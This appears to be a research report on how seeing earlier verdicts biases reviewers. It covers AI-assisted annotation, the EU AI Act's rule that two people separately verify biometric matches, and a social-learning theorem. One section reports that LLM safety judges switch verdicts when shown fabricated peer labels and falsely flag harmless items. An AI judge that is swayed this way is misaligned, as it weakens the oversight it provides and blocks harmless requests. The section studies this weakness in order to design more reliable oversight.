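Explanations do not always cause over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, with two source documents one click away. Some also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, but these differences were not statistically significant.

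The explanations reduced how much evidence people read. Participants opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. They still seem to have read enough to avoid extra mistakes, but a busier reviewer might not. Every participant saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have helped.

In the pilot study, the researchers first asked participants whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and found that participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. To get participants to engage with the AI's verdict, the researchers set a five-minute limit and instead asked whether participants would use the AI's prediction or do more research. How much an AI's verdict influences people may depend on whether the developer asks them to judge the output or the verdict.

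### When a model helps to write its own answer key

An AI's suggestions can also distort the gold answers. In the experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. They chose from 20 themes, and a label counted if at least three of the five applied it. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw labels a language model suggested.

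When annotators saw no suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 assigned were also applied by a majority of annotators. When annotators saw its suggestions, the share was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The share applied by all five annotators rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and was highest when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. The five annotators never saw one another's labels, but their unanimity partly reflected the suggestion they had all seen.

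The suggestions also changed what the annotations appeared to show about the community. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, making this the least common personal motive. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which tied it for second most common.

The researchers then graded the models against the annotators' labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unaided labels. The models' labels stayed the same, but each model scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

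The second grading is circular. Suppose a model labels 100 outputs and gets 50 right. Reviewers who see its labels correct 25 of the mistakes and accept the other 25. If the developer treats the reviewers' labels as gold answers, the model scores 75%, because the 25 mistakes that the reviewers missed count as correct. If the reviewers had accepted every label, it would have scored 100%. The model's score therefore rises as reviewers check less carefully, and a developer could easily mistake their growing inattention for an improvement in the model.

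The unaided labels were not necessarily more accurate than the assisted ones. The themes were subjective, and unaided annotators often disagreed. With 20 themes to keep in mind, some may have missed valid labels that the suggestions helped others notice. But we can't tell from the higher score how much of the change was improvement and how much was copying. A developer can avoid this problem by grading a model only against labels from people who haven't seen its suggestions, even if everyone else on the project uses them.

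### Extra work and extra pay

If reviewers copy an AI's verdict to save effort, the developer could try to make copying less attractive. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) with 2,784 crowdworkers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten figures that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand to control the mistakes.

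The experiment randomly varied three things. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Some participants had to enter the correct figure when they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were incorrect.

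The quality of the first three figures made no difference. People who saw three wrong figures were no better at catching later mistakes, and those who saw three correct ones did not start accepting everything. It seems that people either judged each figure afresh or already had opinions about AI that three examples could not change.

People rejected fewer figures when they had to enter a correction. They missed more of the AI's mistakes but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. Many review forms ask for a written reason only when the reviewer rejects an output. This result suggests that such forms will raise the approval rate whatever the quality of the outputs, which matters most when a missed fault does more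 harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, but it was a weak incentive. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the fee, and couldn't know whether they were likely to reach the top 10%. Jain and colleagues offered much more, doubling the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their sentences right. This larger bonus also did not significantly raise overall accuracy, with or without AI help. Unaided raters did improve on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from about 61% to 67%, but the difference was barely significant. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict over-relied on the AI just as they did without the bonus.

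Paying people for accuracy may have failed in both experiments because it can make them try harder but doesn't help them see which of the AI's verdicts to doubt. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. A convincing explanation of a wrong verdict probably poses a similar problem, because a rater who studies it carefully may end up more convinced. Neither experiment tested paying raters according to how their verdicts compared with those of other reviewers.

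Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of the three manipulations. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, and sceptics may differ in other ways. Every participant saw the AI's figures, so the experiment can't show how much better or worse people would have done without them.

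### AI judges that see a wrong label

An AI judge can also copy earlier verdicts. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six language models judge whether pieces of text were safe or unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading six lines of text presented as coming from other reviewers. In one condition, all six supposed reviewers gave the wrong label, and in the control condition, all six abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe. The table shows how often the panel flagged harmless items.

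| What each AI judge saw | False alarms, average judge | False alarms, panel majority |
|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| The item and six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| The item and six peers who called it unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

In the first two conditions, voting reduced false alarms, since the majority made fewer than the average model on the panel. In the third, at least four of the six models flagged each harmless item, so the majority was wrong on all of them, even when some models were right. One of those items was a question about the best way to gut a fish, which all six models had called safe when they judged it alone.

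The models changed their verdicts in about 75% of cases when pushed towards "unsafe" and 17% when pushed towards "safe", so the panel missed only slightly more harmful items than before (7.7%, up from 6.3%). Most of the added errors were harmless outputs judged unsafe, which a developer might overlook if it checked only for missed harmful content.

These numbers come from an extreme test, in which the peers were unanimous and always wrong. A single wrong peer raised the rate at which models switched to "unsafe" by about twelve percentage points. The six models were also mostly small and dated from 2024. Among newer commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini switched on 8% to 20% of harmless items and GPT-5.4 mini on 12% to 58%, depending on the dataset. Other work also suggests that AI judges' reactions to context are hard to predict. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges that saw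 other models' contributions changed their ratings of an identical answer, some upwards and some downwards. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that earlier scores compromise an AI judge's independence. A developer would have to test the model it uses with the messages that model will see in practice.

The risk is greatest when the sequence of reviewers includes both people and AI judges. Suppose a person wrongly rejects a draft, and the review software includes that verdict in the AI judge's prompt. The AI judge repeats it. The next person sees two rejections that seem independent, although only the first came from an independent look at the draft, and this can start a cascade. Hu and Qu point to separate contexts as a safeguard, so that no AI judge sees the others' discussion. A developer can arrange this more easily than blind review among people, because an AI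 judge sees only what the developer puts in its prompt and can't ask a colleague what they thought.

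## A European rule that two people must separately verify an AI identification

Developers can usually decide whether a second reviewer sees the first verdict. For remote biometric identification, such as a face-recognition match from a security camera, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require that at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" the identification before an organisation acts on it. The Act does not specify whether the second person may see that the first has already confirmed the match.

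### Who has to check what

A *remote biometric identification system* identifies people by comparing their faces, voices or other features with a database, without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guide gives examples such as software that searches stadium footage for the people responsible for an incident, or identifies a suspected burglar from a private security camera. Unlocking a phone doesn't count. A face scan at a stadium gate doesn't count either, because visitors step in front of the camera to get in.

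The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must build the safeguard into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer cannot act on an identification until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have confirmed it. For example, a stadium operator could not ban a fan because of an identification that only one guard had checked.

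The rule covers only identifications that the deployer wants to act on. Nobody has to check a search that finds no match, so the two people can stop a false identification but can't recover a missed one. If either of them refuses to confirm, the deployer does not yet have its two confirmations, but the paragraph contains no instructions for handling a disagreement and does not expressly stop the deployer from asking a third person.

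Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a police force can't exempt itself merely for convenience. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extend "law enforcement" to work done on behalf of the authorities. A private firm that searches footage for the police might therefore also be exempt, though a broadcaster searching its own archive would not be. Because police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, the exemption could considerably reduce the rule's reach.

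The requirement applies from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed it. The Omnibus did not change the requirement's wording, which matches the 2024 text. The European Commission's *Article 14* page marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and the requirement is not among them.

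### Does a second person who sees the first verdict check "separately"?

The Act does not define "separately". Two guards who study a match together and agree on an answer have probably not verified it separately, while two who record their verdicts without seeing each other's clearly have. The difficult case is a guard who opens the match alone, sees that a colleague has confirmed it, and then confirms it too.

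*Recital 73* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the rule by noting that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified. Recitals are introductory notes that help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. Under this one, the two checkers may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and it "could be sufficient" for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs.

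This recital is a weak defence for a deployer who lets the second guard see the first verdict. The deployer could argue that two people each performed a check, that the log contains both names, and that the legislators wanted the process to be quick. But the sentence about logs presupposes that the verifications were separate, and recording a copied verdict doesn't make it separate.

The purpose of the rule supports the stricter reading. If the legislators wanted a second person to catch false matches, a second verdict that depends on the first is much less useful. The word "separately" must also add something to the requirement of two people, although it could simply rule out a joint decision. Delay is a weak argument against blind verification, because two people who don't see each other's verdicts can work at the same time.

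Article 14 also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output. The article does not mention over-relying on a colleague. The legislators may have thought that the word "separately" covered this danger, or they may not have considered it.

The available guidance doesn't settle whether one verifier may see the other's result. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, recommends a procedure for separate verification by two people but doesn't address this question. At one point it restates the rule as verification by "two separate persons", which shifts the emphasis from separate checks to separate people. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, emphasizes separate checks by paraphrasing the rule as requiring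 that two people "independently verify" the match, but VDE has no authority to interpret the Act. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, but they concern which systems count as high-risk, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains.

A European standard may eventually settle how independent the two reviewers must be. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft on human oversight, contains a clause on AI identification systems headed "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The heading suggests that the drafters want more than a record that two different people did the check, but independence could still mean hiding each reviewer's verdict from the other, giving them separate managers or merely giving them separate log-ins. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments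 until 7 October, so the clause may change. If the EU adopts the final version as a harmonised standard, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

The law is not yet settled on whether the second person may see the first verdict. A provider who hides the first verdict until the second person has recorded their own would comply under either reading.

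### Face matching after someone else has decided

The legal question matters more if an earlier decision strongly sways the next person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who had misjudged easy pairs of celebrity photographs. The others each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that they were different people to "absolutely certain" that they were the same person.

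One group judged the pairs without help. The other two groups saw a decision, "same person" or "different people", beside each pair. The researchers told one of these groups that the decisions came from a person and the other that they came from a computer. In fact, the researchers had assigned the decisions so that each pair was marked "same" for half of the volunteers and "different" for the rest, which meant the decisions contained no information about the faces.

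| Label beside the pair | Called a true match "same" | Called a false match "same" | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

Volunteers who saw the label "same person" accepted a false match about one and a half times as often as those who saw "different people". On the seven-point scale, the label moved the average rating by 0.39 points. The paper's abstract describes a shift of "a full step", but this applies only around the middle of the scale, where a label could turn "I am not sure" into "somewhat certain". Average accuracy hardly changed, so a deployer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the effect.

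The label had almost the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a person or a computer. The "same" label raised acceptance of false matches by 8.3 percentage points in the first case and 8.7 points in the second. Yet 18% said at the start that they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8% who did not trust computers. The similarity of the two effects is the most relevant result for Article 14(5), because it suggests that a colleague's confirmation can sway a checker as much as the system's own match does.

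Howard and colleagues also examined why the volunteers' answers changed. People who saw "same" required less resemblance before they called two faces the same. The researchers found no clear sign that the labels made people worse at telling true matches from false ones, as would be expected if the labels had distracted them from the photographs. As in the standard cascade model, deferring to an earlier verdict can be sensible, but it makes the second verdict less useful as a check on the first.

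Both checkers know that the system has declared a match, so each might behave like a volunteer who saw "same person". As a rough estimate, one checker would then confirm 250 of every 1,000 false matches. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would confirm about 63. If the second copied every confirmation by the first, both would confirm the same 250. If they judged independently but the deployer asked a third person after every disagreement and acted on any two confirmations, about 156 false matches would get through.

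Independent checking also misses more true matches. At the same rates, both checkers would confirm only 52% of true matches, compared with 72% if the second always copied the first. A deployer under pressure to identify people may therefore prefer a second checker who agrees easily. Trained staff with clearer photographs should miss fewer true matches than these volunteers, who had no special training and saw pairs the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

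The figure of 63 is probably too low in practice, because the two people's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An algorithm's false matches tend to be people who look alike, and Howard and colleagues point out that the same facial features may mislead both people and algorithms. Hiding the first person's verdict from the second doesn't remove this shared error, and both people still know the system's verdict. A deployer could weaken the influence of the system's verdict by mixing in pairs of faces that the system had rejected, without telling the checkers which ones.

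The experiment doesn't show how much a colleague's confirmation influences a checker who also sees the system's identification. Each volunteer saw at most one earlier decision about a pair, whereas the second checker in the difficult legal case sees two that agree. The colleague's confirmation might add little, or it might make a doubtful checker feel that the matter is settled.

Later experiments have mostly examined an algorithm's influence on one person. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm's decision swayed people more when masks hid part of the face. The same may happen with dark or blurred camera footage, where a second opinion is most needed. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people relied on the system more when they had to hurry. A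 deployer who rushes the checks because the recital warns about delays could therefore make them less useful.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which a fictitious algorithm gave the right answer on 60% of trials, a wrong one on 20% and no answer on the rest. The researchers told people to ignore its labels, but people followed them anyway. Telling the second checker to disregard a colleague's verdict is therefore a poor substitute for hiding it.

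In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, participants overruled many of the system's correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even when those mistakes occurred only on pairs that more than 89% of people could judge correctly. The system's help improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than the system alone. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* also found that automated help made people better at catching rare mismatches but could bias them toward wrong answers.

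Letting the two checkers confer would not restore their independence either. Howard and colleagues cite research by Dowsett and Burton in which working in pairs improved face matching. The improvement was no greater than the better member's ability would explain, or was smaller than it could have been if the two people's errors were independent.

### Telling two checks from one check and a copy

A log that meets only the Act's minimum requirements would not show a regulator whether the second person copied the first. The list in the European Commission's *Article 12* page covers the start and end of each use of the system, the database it searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. If guards A and B both confirm a match from a stadium camera, the log must contain their names, but it need not record their individual verdicts, who went first,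 when each of them decided or what was on their screens. The log could look the same whether B studied the photographs for five minutes or just clicked "confirm" below A's name.

A more useful log would record when each guard opened the match and when each submitted a verdict. If B submitted before A did, B can't have copied A's recorded verdict. If B submitted second, the times alone don't show whether B copied A. A confirmation after three seconds looks suspicious, but B may have recognised an obvious match, and a slow confirmation may only mean that B took a break.

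The log therefore also has to record what each guard could see before deciding, including the system's confidence score and any verdict or comment from the other guard. This is practical, since the English breast-screening software already records whether the second reader was blinded. If a guard can reveal the other verdict before submitting, the log should record that too. It should also keep each guard's original verdict, even if the guard later changes it.

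Refusals are as important to record as confirmations, because a log of only the identifications the deployer acted on will show two people agreeing every time, however independently they worked. With refusals included, a regulator could compare how often B rejects matches that A has confirmed when A's verdict is visible and when it is hidden. If B rejects 10% when it is hidden and 2% when it is visible, copying is a likely explanation, provided the two sets of matches are equally difficult. The regulator could also use the refusals to detect a deployer who keeps asking new people until two agree.

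Even this log can show only that the software hid A's verdict, not that A didn't tell B. The recital allows both people to work for the same organisation, so they may sit at adjacent desks. If A's verdict was visible, the log can show only that B could have copied it, and in a single case the regulator can't tell whether B did.

Planted mistakes could provide more direct evidence. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which a system produces wrong outputs in a test environment to check whether its users trust it too much. A deployer could adapt this by showing some second checkers a false match with an invented confirmation from a colleague, and showing others the same match without the confirmation. AESIA would keep such errors out of live use because they could lead to real mistakes.

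Regulators may also have little time to examine the records. AESIA's *Records guide* (2025) says that providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Someone who learns of a false identification after eight months may find that the logs have been deleted. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging, has a clause headed "Natural persons involved in review". That clause would be a natural place to require logs to include more than the reviewers' names.

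## A theorem on disclosure and finite budgets

A provider who hides the first confirmation from the second checker gets an independent verdict but withholds information that might have helped that person. Developers face the same trade-off with every reviewer in a line, but they can also pay reviewers to go against the majority. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) worked out mathematically what someone who controls both disclosure and pay can achieve. They released the paper in February and revised it in October.

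The paper deals with people who decide in turn, not with AI outputs in particular. It proves that when very strong evidence is rare, no disclosure rule can keep the expected number of wrong verdicts finite in an infinite sequence of people. Payments can keep it finite, but only if the sums offered add up to infinity. The October version shows that the sums actually paid can still be tiny.

### Readings of varying strength

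The set-up matches the earlier five-reviewer example, except that the line of reviewers is endless and readings vary in strength instead of all being right 70% of the time. Each reviewer's own reading gives them a *private belief* *q*, the probability that the draft is good given that reading alone. A reviewer with *q* = 0.5 has learned nothing from the reading, and one with *q* = 0.01 has found almost conclusive evidence that the draft is bad. A reviewer gains 1 from a right verdict and 0 from a wrong one.

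*F*(*q*) is the share of private beliefs at or below *q*, counting good and bad drafts together. In the uniform case, which is the simplest, every belief between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so *F*(*q*) = *q*. Reviewers who follow only their own reading are then right 75% of the time.

The theorem depends on how fast *F* shrinks near zero. Readings are *tail-regular* if, for small *q*, *F*(*q*) stays between two fixed multiples of *q*^α for some positive number α, the *tail exponent*. The distribution is symmetric, so the same exponent describes beliefs near 1. A higher α means near-conclusive readings are rarer. The table gives three examples from the beta distributions, a standard family that includes the uniform distribution.

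| Tail exponent α | Own reading is right | Readings at least 99% sure, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 13% |
| 1 (uniform) | 75% | 2% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.06% |

The tail exponent describes only the extremes, so it may not reflect how good reviewers are on average. Suppose reviewers learn almost nothing from 99 of every 100 drafts, but their readings of the other one follow the top row of the table. Their tail exponent is 0.5, which is lower than the exponent for the much more accurate reviewers in the middle row.

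### Finite mistakes with an infinite average

Tail-regular readings can be arbitrarily strong, so by Smith and Sørensen's result the line of reviewers settles on the right verdict after finitely many wrong ones. Efficient learning also requires the expected number of wrong verdicts to be finite.

The number of wrong verdicts can always be finite and still have an infinite average. Suppose the chance of at least *n* wrong verdicts is 1/*n*, for every *n*. The average is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. Most lines contain few mistakes, but the rare long runs of mistakes are long enough to make the average infinite.

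Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found that learning without intervention is efficient exactly when the integral of 1/*F*(*x*) from 0 to 1 is finite. For tail-regular readings this is true only if α is below 1, so of the table's three rows, only the top one meets this condition. The condition is the same whether each reviewer sees all earlier verdicts or just the last one.

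The uniform case lies exactly on the boundary. The odds that the draft is good start at 1 to 1, and each approval in an unbroken run adds 2, so they are 3 to 1 after the first approval, 5 to 1 after the second and 99 to 1 after the 49th. The next reviewer will then reject only if, based on their own reading alone, they put the chance that the draft is good below 1%. If the draft is bad, that happens 2% of the time. The longer the wrong run lasts, the less likely the next reviewer is to end it.

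Rosenberg and Vieille show in their *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"* (2019) that the probability that the first *n* reviewers all approve a bad draft is about 1/(3.14*n*). They also show that if each reviewer sees only the previous verdict, the *n*th verdict is wrong with probability about 1/*n*. Summing their formula gives about 5.4 expected wrong verdicts among the first thousand reviewers and 12.3 among the first million. The total grows without limit, but very slowly.

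The earlier readings contain enough evidence to keep the expected number of mistakes finite. If reviewers could see all of those readings instead of the verdicts, each additional uniform reading would eventually cut the chance of a mistake by about 21%. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, proved that people always learn more slowly from others' actions than from the evidence behind those actions, though for some kinds of evidence the gap can be made arbitrarily small.

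### Coarser information and a payment for one verdict

Brandl and colleagues add a *planner*, who has the developer's role. The planner sees every verdict but not the readings or the truth. Before each reviewer decides, the planner chooses what to disclose about the earlier verdicts and what to pay.

Disclosure can range from the complete record to nothing. The planner can also show only the last few verdicts, or toss a coin to decide whether to show everything or nothing. The planner cannot mislead reviewers, because they know the disclosure rule and allow for it. If the planner reports only that "most reviewers approved", a reviewer averages over all the records that would have produced that message. The result is the reviewer's *social belief*, the probability that the draft is good given what the planner disclosed, before the reviewer considers their own reading of the draft.

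Economists call reviewers who see no earlier verdicts "sacrificial lambs". Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) studied them in *How fragile are information cascades?*, using lines where the strength of readings is limited and a wrong cascade could otherwise last forever. If the reviewer in place *t* relies only on their own reading with probability *c*/*t*, for a suitable constant *c*, the chance of a mistake falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and no policy of this kind does better in the long run. This is much better than a permanent wrong cascade, but learning still isn't efficient, because the expected number of mistakes grows without limit as the line gets longer.

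Showing reviewers a little of the record can also be worse than showing them all of it. Rosenberg and Vieille proved that if each reviewer sees one earlier verdict picked at random, learning is inefficient even when α is below 1. Early mistakes stay in the pool the planner draws from.

A reviewer receives the payment for giving one particular verdict, whether or not it is right. The payment may depend on the social belief and is measured in units of the value of a right verdict. It must be less than 1, because a reviewer offered 1 or more would give the subsidised verdict whatever the evidence.

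The *budget* is the expected total of payments the planner offers, and the *expenditure* is the expected total that reviewers actually collect. If the planner offers 0.5 for a rejection and 1% of reviewers reject, the offer adds 0.5 to the budget and 0.005 to the expenditure.

### Paying for dissent when the line is 99% sure

Suppose private beliefs are uniform and the social belief is 0.99, as it is after 49 approvals in a row. The planner discloses everything and offers a payment *s* to the next reviewer for rejecting the draft. A reviewer who, after weighing all the evidence, thinks the draft is good with probability *p* expects *p* from approving and 1 − *p* + *s* from rejecting, and so rejects if *p* is below (1 + *s*)/2. By Bayes' rule, this means rejecting whenever the private belief *q* is below a cut-off *c*, where

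*c*/(1 − *c*) = (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*) × 0.01/0.99.

With no offer, the cut-off is 0.01. An offer of 0.5 triples its odds, and an offer of 0.9 multiplies them by 19.

In the uniform case, a private belief falls below *c* with probability *c*² if the draft is good and 2*c* − *c*² if it is bad. The overall chance of a rejection is therefore 0.99*c*² + 0.01(2*c* − *c*²), and the expected payment is *s* times that.

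| | No offer | Offer of 0.5 | Offer of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for rejecting | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.161 |
| Chance of a rejection | 0.03% | 0.14% | 2.9% |
| Chance of a rejection if the draft is bad | 2.0% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| Chance of a rejection if the draft is good | 0.01% | 0.09% | 2.6% |
| Expected payment | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.026 |
| Chance that this verdict is wrong | 0.99% | 1.03% | 3.3% |
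| Social belief after a rejection | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Social belief after an approval | 0.9902 | 0.9906 | 0.9928 |

An offer of 0.9 makes a wrong run about 15 times as likely to end at this reviewer, for an expected payment of under 3% of the value of a right verdict. But it also makes the reviewer more than three times as likely to be wrong, because most of the additional rejections are of good drafts. A rejection is also weaker evidence. Without an offer, a single dissent after 49 approvals lowers the social belief from 99% to 33%, since only someone with very strong evidence would have dissented. With the offer, the same dissent lowers it only to 90%.

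The last row shows the planner's difficulty. An approval from someone who turned down an offer of 0.9 is better evidence than an ordinary approval, so it raises the social belief further. The next reviewer then needs a larger offer to stay equally responsive. To keep the cut-off at 0.01, the planner must offer 0.98 once the social belief reaches 0.9999, and 0.9998 once it reaches 0.999999.

### Theorem 1

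Suppose α is at least 1, so learning is inefficient without intervention. The October version of Theorem 1 implies that under any combination of disclosure and payments that makes learning efficient, the offers come arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, with probability 1. Infinitely many offers therefore exceed one half, so the budget is infinite.

This rules out more than a shortage of money. A planner who has unlimited funds but never offers more than 0.9 will also fail.

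If the planner makes no payments and α is at least 1, no disclosure rule makes learning efficient. The expected number of wrong verdicts is infinite under blind review, a partial record, randomly chosen sacrificial lambs, or any mixture of these.

Disclosure can still make a difference, and showing everything isn't always best. Brandl and colleagues give an example in which a reviewer very occasionally finds conclusive evidence and otherwise has a reading that is right two times in three. If the second reviewer sees the first verdict, they follow it even when their own ordinary reading disagrees, because the first reviewer might have had conclusive evidence. Everyone after that does the same until someone finds conclusive evidence to the contrary, so a wrong run starts about one time in three. If the planner hides the first verdict from the second reviewer, the third can combine two independent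 verdicts with their own reading. A wrong run then starts only if at least two of the three readings are wrong, with probability 7/27, or about 26%. These readings are not tail-regular, but some tail-regular readings come close enough to give the same improvement.

### How the proof works

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a planner with a finite budget keeps the expected number of wrong verdicts finite.

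One lemma limits how much a reviewer's own reading can help. It compares the reviewer with someone who has the same disclosed information and the same offer but hasn't read the draft. If that information points to the wrong verdict, the reviewer will still give the wrong verdict whenever their own reading also points the wrong way. In the uniform case their reading does so a quarter of the time, so the reviewer makes at least a quarter as many mistakes as the person who hasn't read the draft. The planner knows at least as much about the earlier verdicts as either of them. So if the planner made a best guess before each verdict and the reviewers' mistakes added up to a finite number, the planner's mistakes would too, and the planner's chance of guessing wrong would have to shrink to zero.

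The other lemma limits how fast the planner can become certain. Certainty here is the size of the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which is 0 when the odds are even, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. On average, one verdict adds at most a constant times the sum of two quantities: the chance that someone relying only on the disclosed information and the offer would be mistaken, and the average size of the offer.

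To see where that limit comes from, suppose the draft is probably good, with a chance *m* that it is bad, and the planner makes no offer. The reviewer's cut-off is then *m*. They almost always approve, and the approval adds certainty roughly in proportion to *m*^α. A rejection would be far more informative but is so unlikely that it adds little on average. If α is at least 1, *m*^α is no larger than *m*, so the planner gains certainty no faster than the line accumulates expected mistakes. If α is 0.5 and *m* is 0.01, *m*^α is 0.1, ten times as large as *m*. Certainty can then grow without bound while the mistakes add up to a finite number, which is why learning is efficient when α is below 1.

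Offers don't get around this, because an offer shifts the cut-off by at most its own size. If the expected mistakes and the offers both have finite totals, the planner's average certainty stays below some fixed limit. But a planner with limited certainty keeps making mistakes. For example, if the log-odds average at most 5, the chance of a wrong guess never falls below 0.7%. That chance was supposed to shrink to zero, so the assumption was false.

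This is the February argument, and it covers finite budgets. The planner also fails when offers are capped, because the formula for the cut-off limits what an offer can do. An offer of at most 0.9 can multiply the odds of the cut-off by at most 19, however certain the line has become. Reviewers then reveal more than they otherwise would, but only by a fixed factor, so the lemma still holds with a larger constant.

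### Giving orders instead of incentives

A planner who could tell reviewers which cut-off to use would succeed for every tail exponent, so the coarseness of a two-way verdict is not the obstacle. For the uniform case, a 2017 draft of Rosenberg and Vieille's paper had already constructed cut-offs under which the chance of a mistake falls exponentially, almost as it would if all the readings were public.

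Suppose readings are uniform and the planner orders the reviewer in place *t* to use a cut-off proportional to *t*^(−2/3) when the record favours approval. Without this order, reviewers in a long run of approvals would let the cut-off shrink faster, in proportion to 1/*t*. If the run is wrong, each reviewer ends it with a probability of about twice the cut-off. The sum of these probabilities grows quickly under the planner's order, so wrong runs end soon. If the run is right, each reviewer wrongly breaks it with a probability equal to the cut-off squared, which is proportional to *t*^(−4/3). The sum of these probabilities is finite, so the order causes only a limited number of needless rejections.

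Self-interested reviewers won't follow such an order, because the additional dissent would hurt them and benefit only later reviewers. This is the herd externality that Banerjee described.

People may, however, behave in this useful way by mistake. In *The hazards and benefits of condescension in social learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) model reviewers who read their own evidence correctly but underestimate everyone else's. These reviewers think that other people's readings have a higher tail exponent than they do, which means they think near-conclusive evidence is rarer among their colleagues than it is. Learning is efficient if the exponent they imagine exceeds the true one by less than 1, whatever the true exponent. A planner who gave orders could copy the cut-offs that these mildly condescending reviewers choose.

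Reviewers who overestimate their colleagues defer to them too easily, so a run of wrong verdicts can last forever. Reviewers whose imagined exponent is too high by 1 or more trust the record so little that no run lasts, right or wrong, and both verdicts keep appearing indefinitely. Even mildly condescending reviewers are themselves right less often than they would be if they weighed the same record correctly.

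Arieli and colleagues connect their result to Weizsäcker's finding that people in urn experiments give earlier guesses too little weight. The connection is suggestive at best, because the theorem concerns how often people believe extremely strong evidence turns up. Urn experiments don't measure that belief, and the evidence from a drawn ball has a fixed strength.

### Theorem 2

The October version also shows that an infinite budget need not mean infinite expenditure. By Theorem 2, for any α of at least 1 and any positive amount, some payment scheme makes learning efficient with expenditure below that amount, without the planner hiding anything. By Theorem 1, any such scheme has an infinite budget.

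The scheme uses payments to get self-interested reviewers to keep the cut-offs that a planner might have ordered. It sets a minimum cut-off of η*t*^(−1/β) for the reviewer in place *t*, where β is between α and α + 1 and η is a small constant that the planner chooses. While the social belief is moderate, reviewers dissent readily enough and the planner offers nothing. Once the social belief favours one verdict so strongly that the next reviewer's cut-off would fall below the minimum, the planner offers just enough for the opposite verdict to raise the cut-off to the minimum. The exponent imagined by Arieli and colleagues' condescending reviewers must lie in the same range as β.

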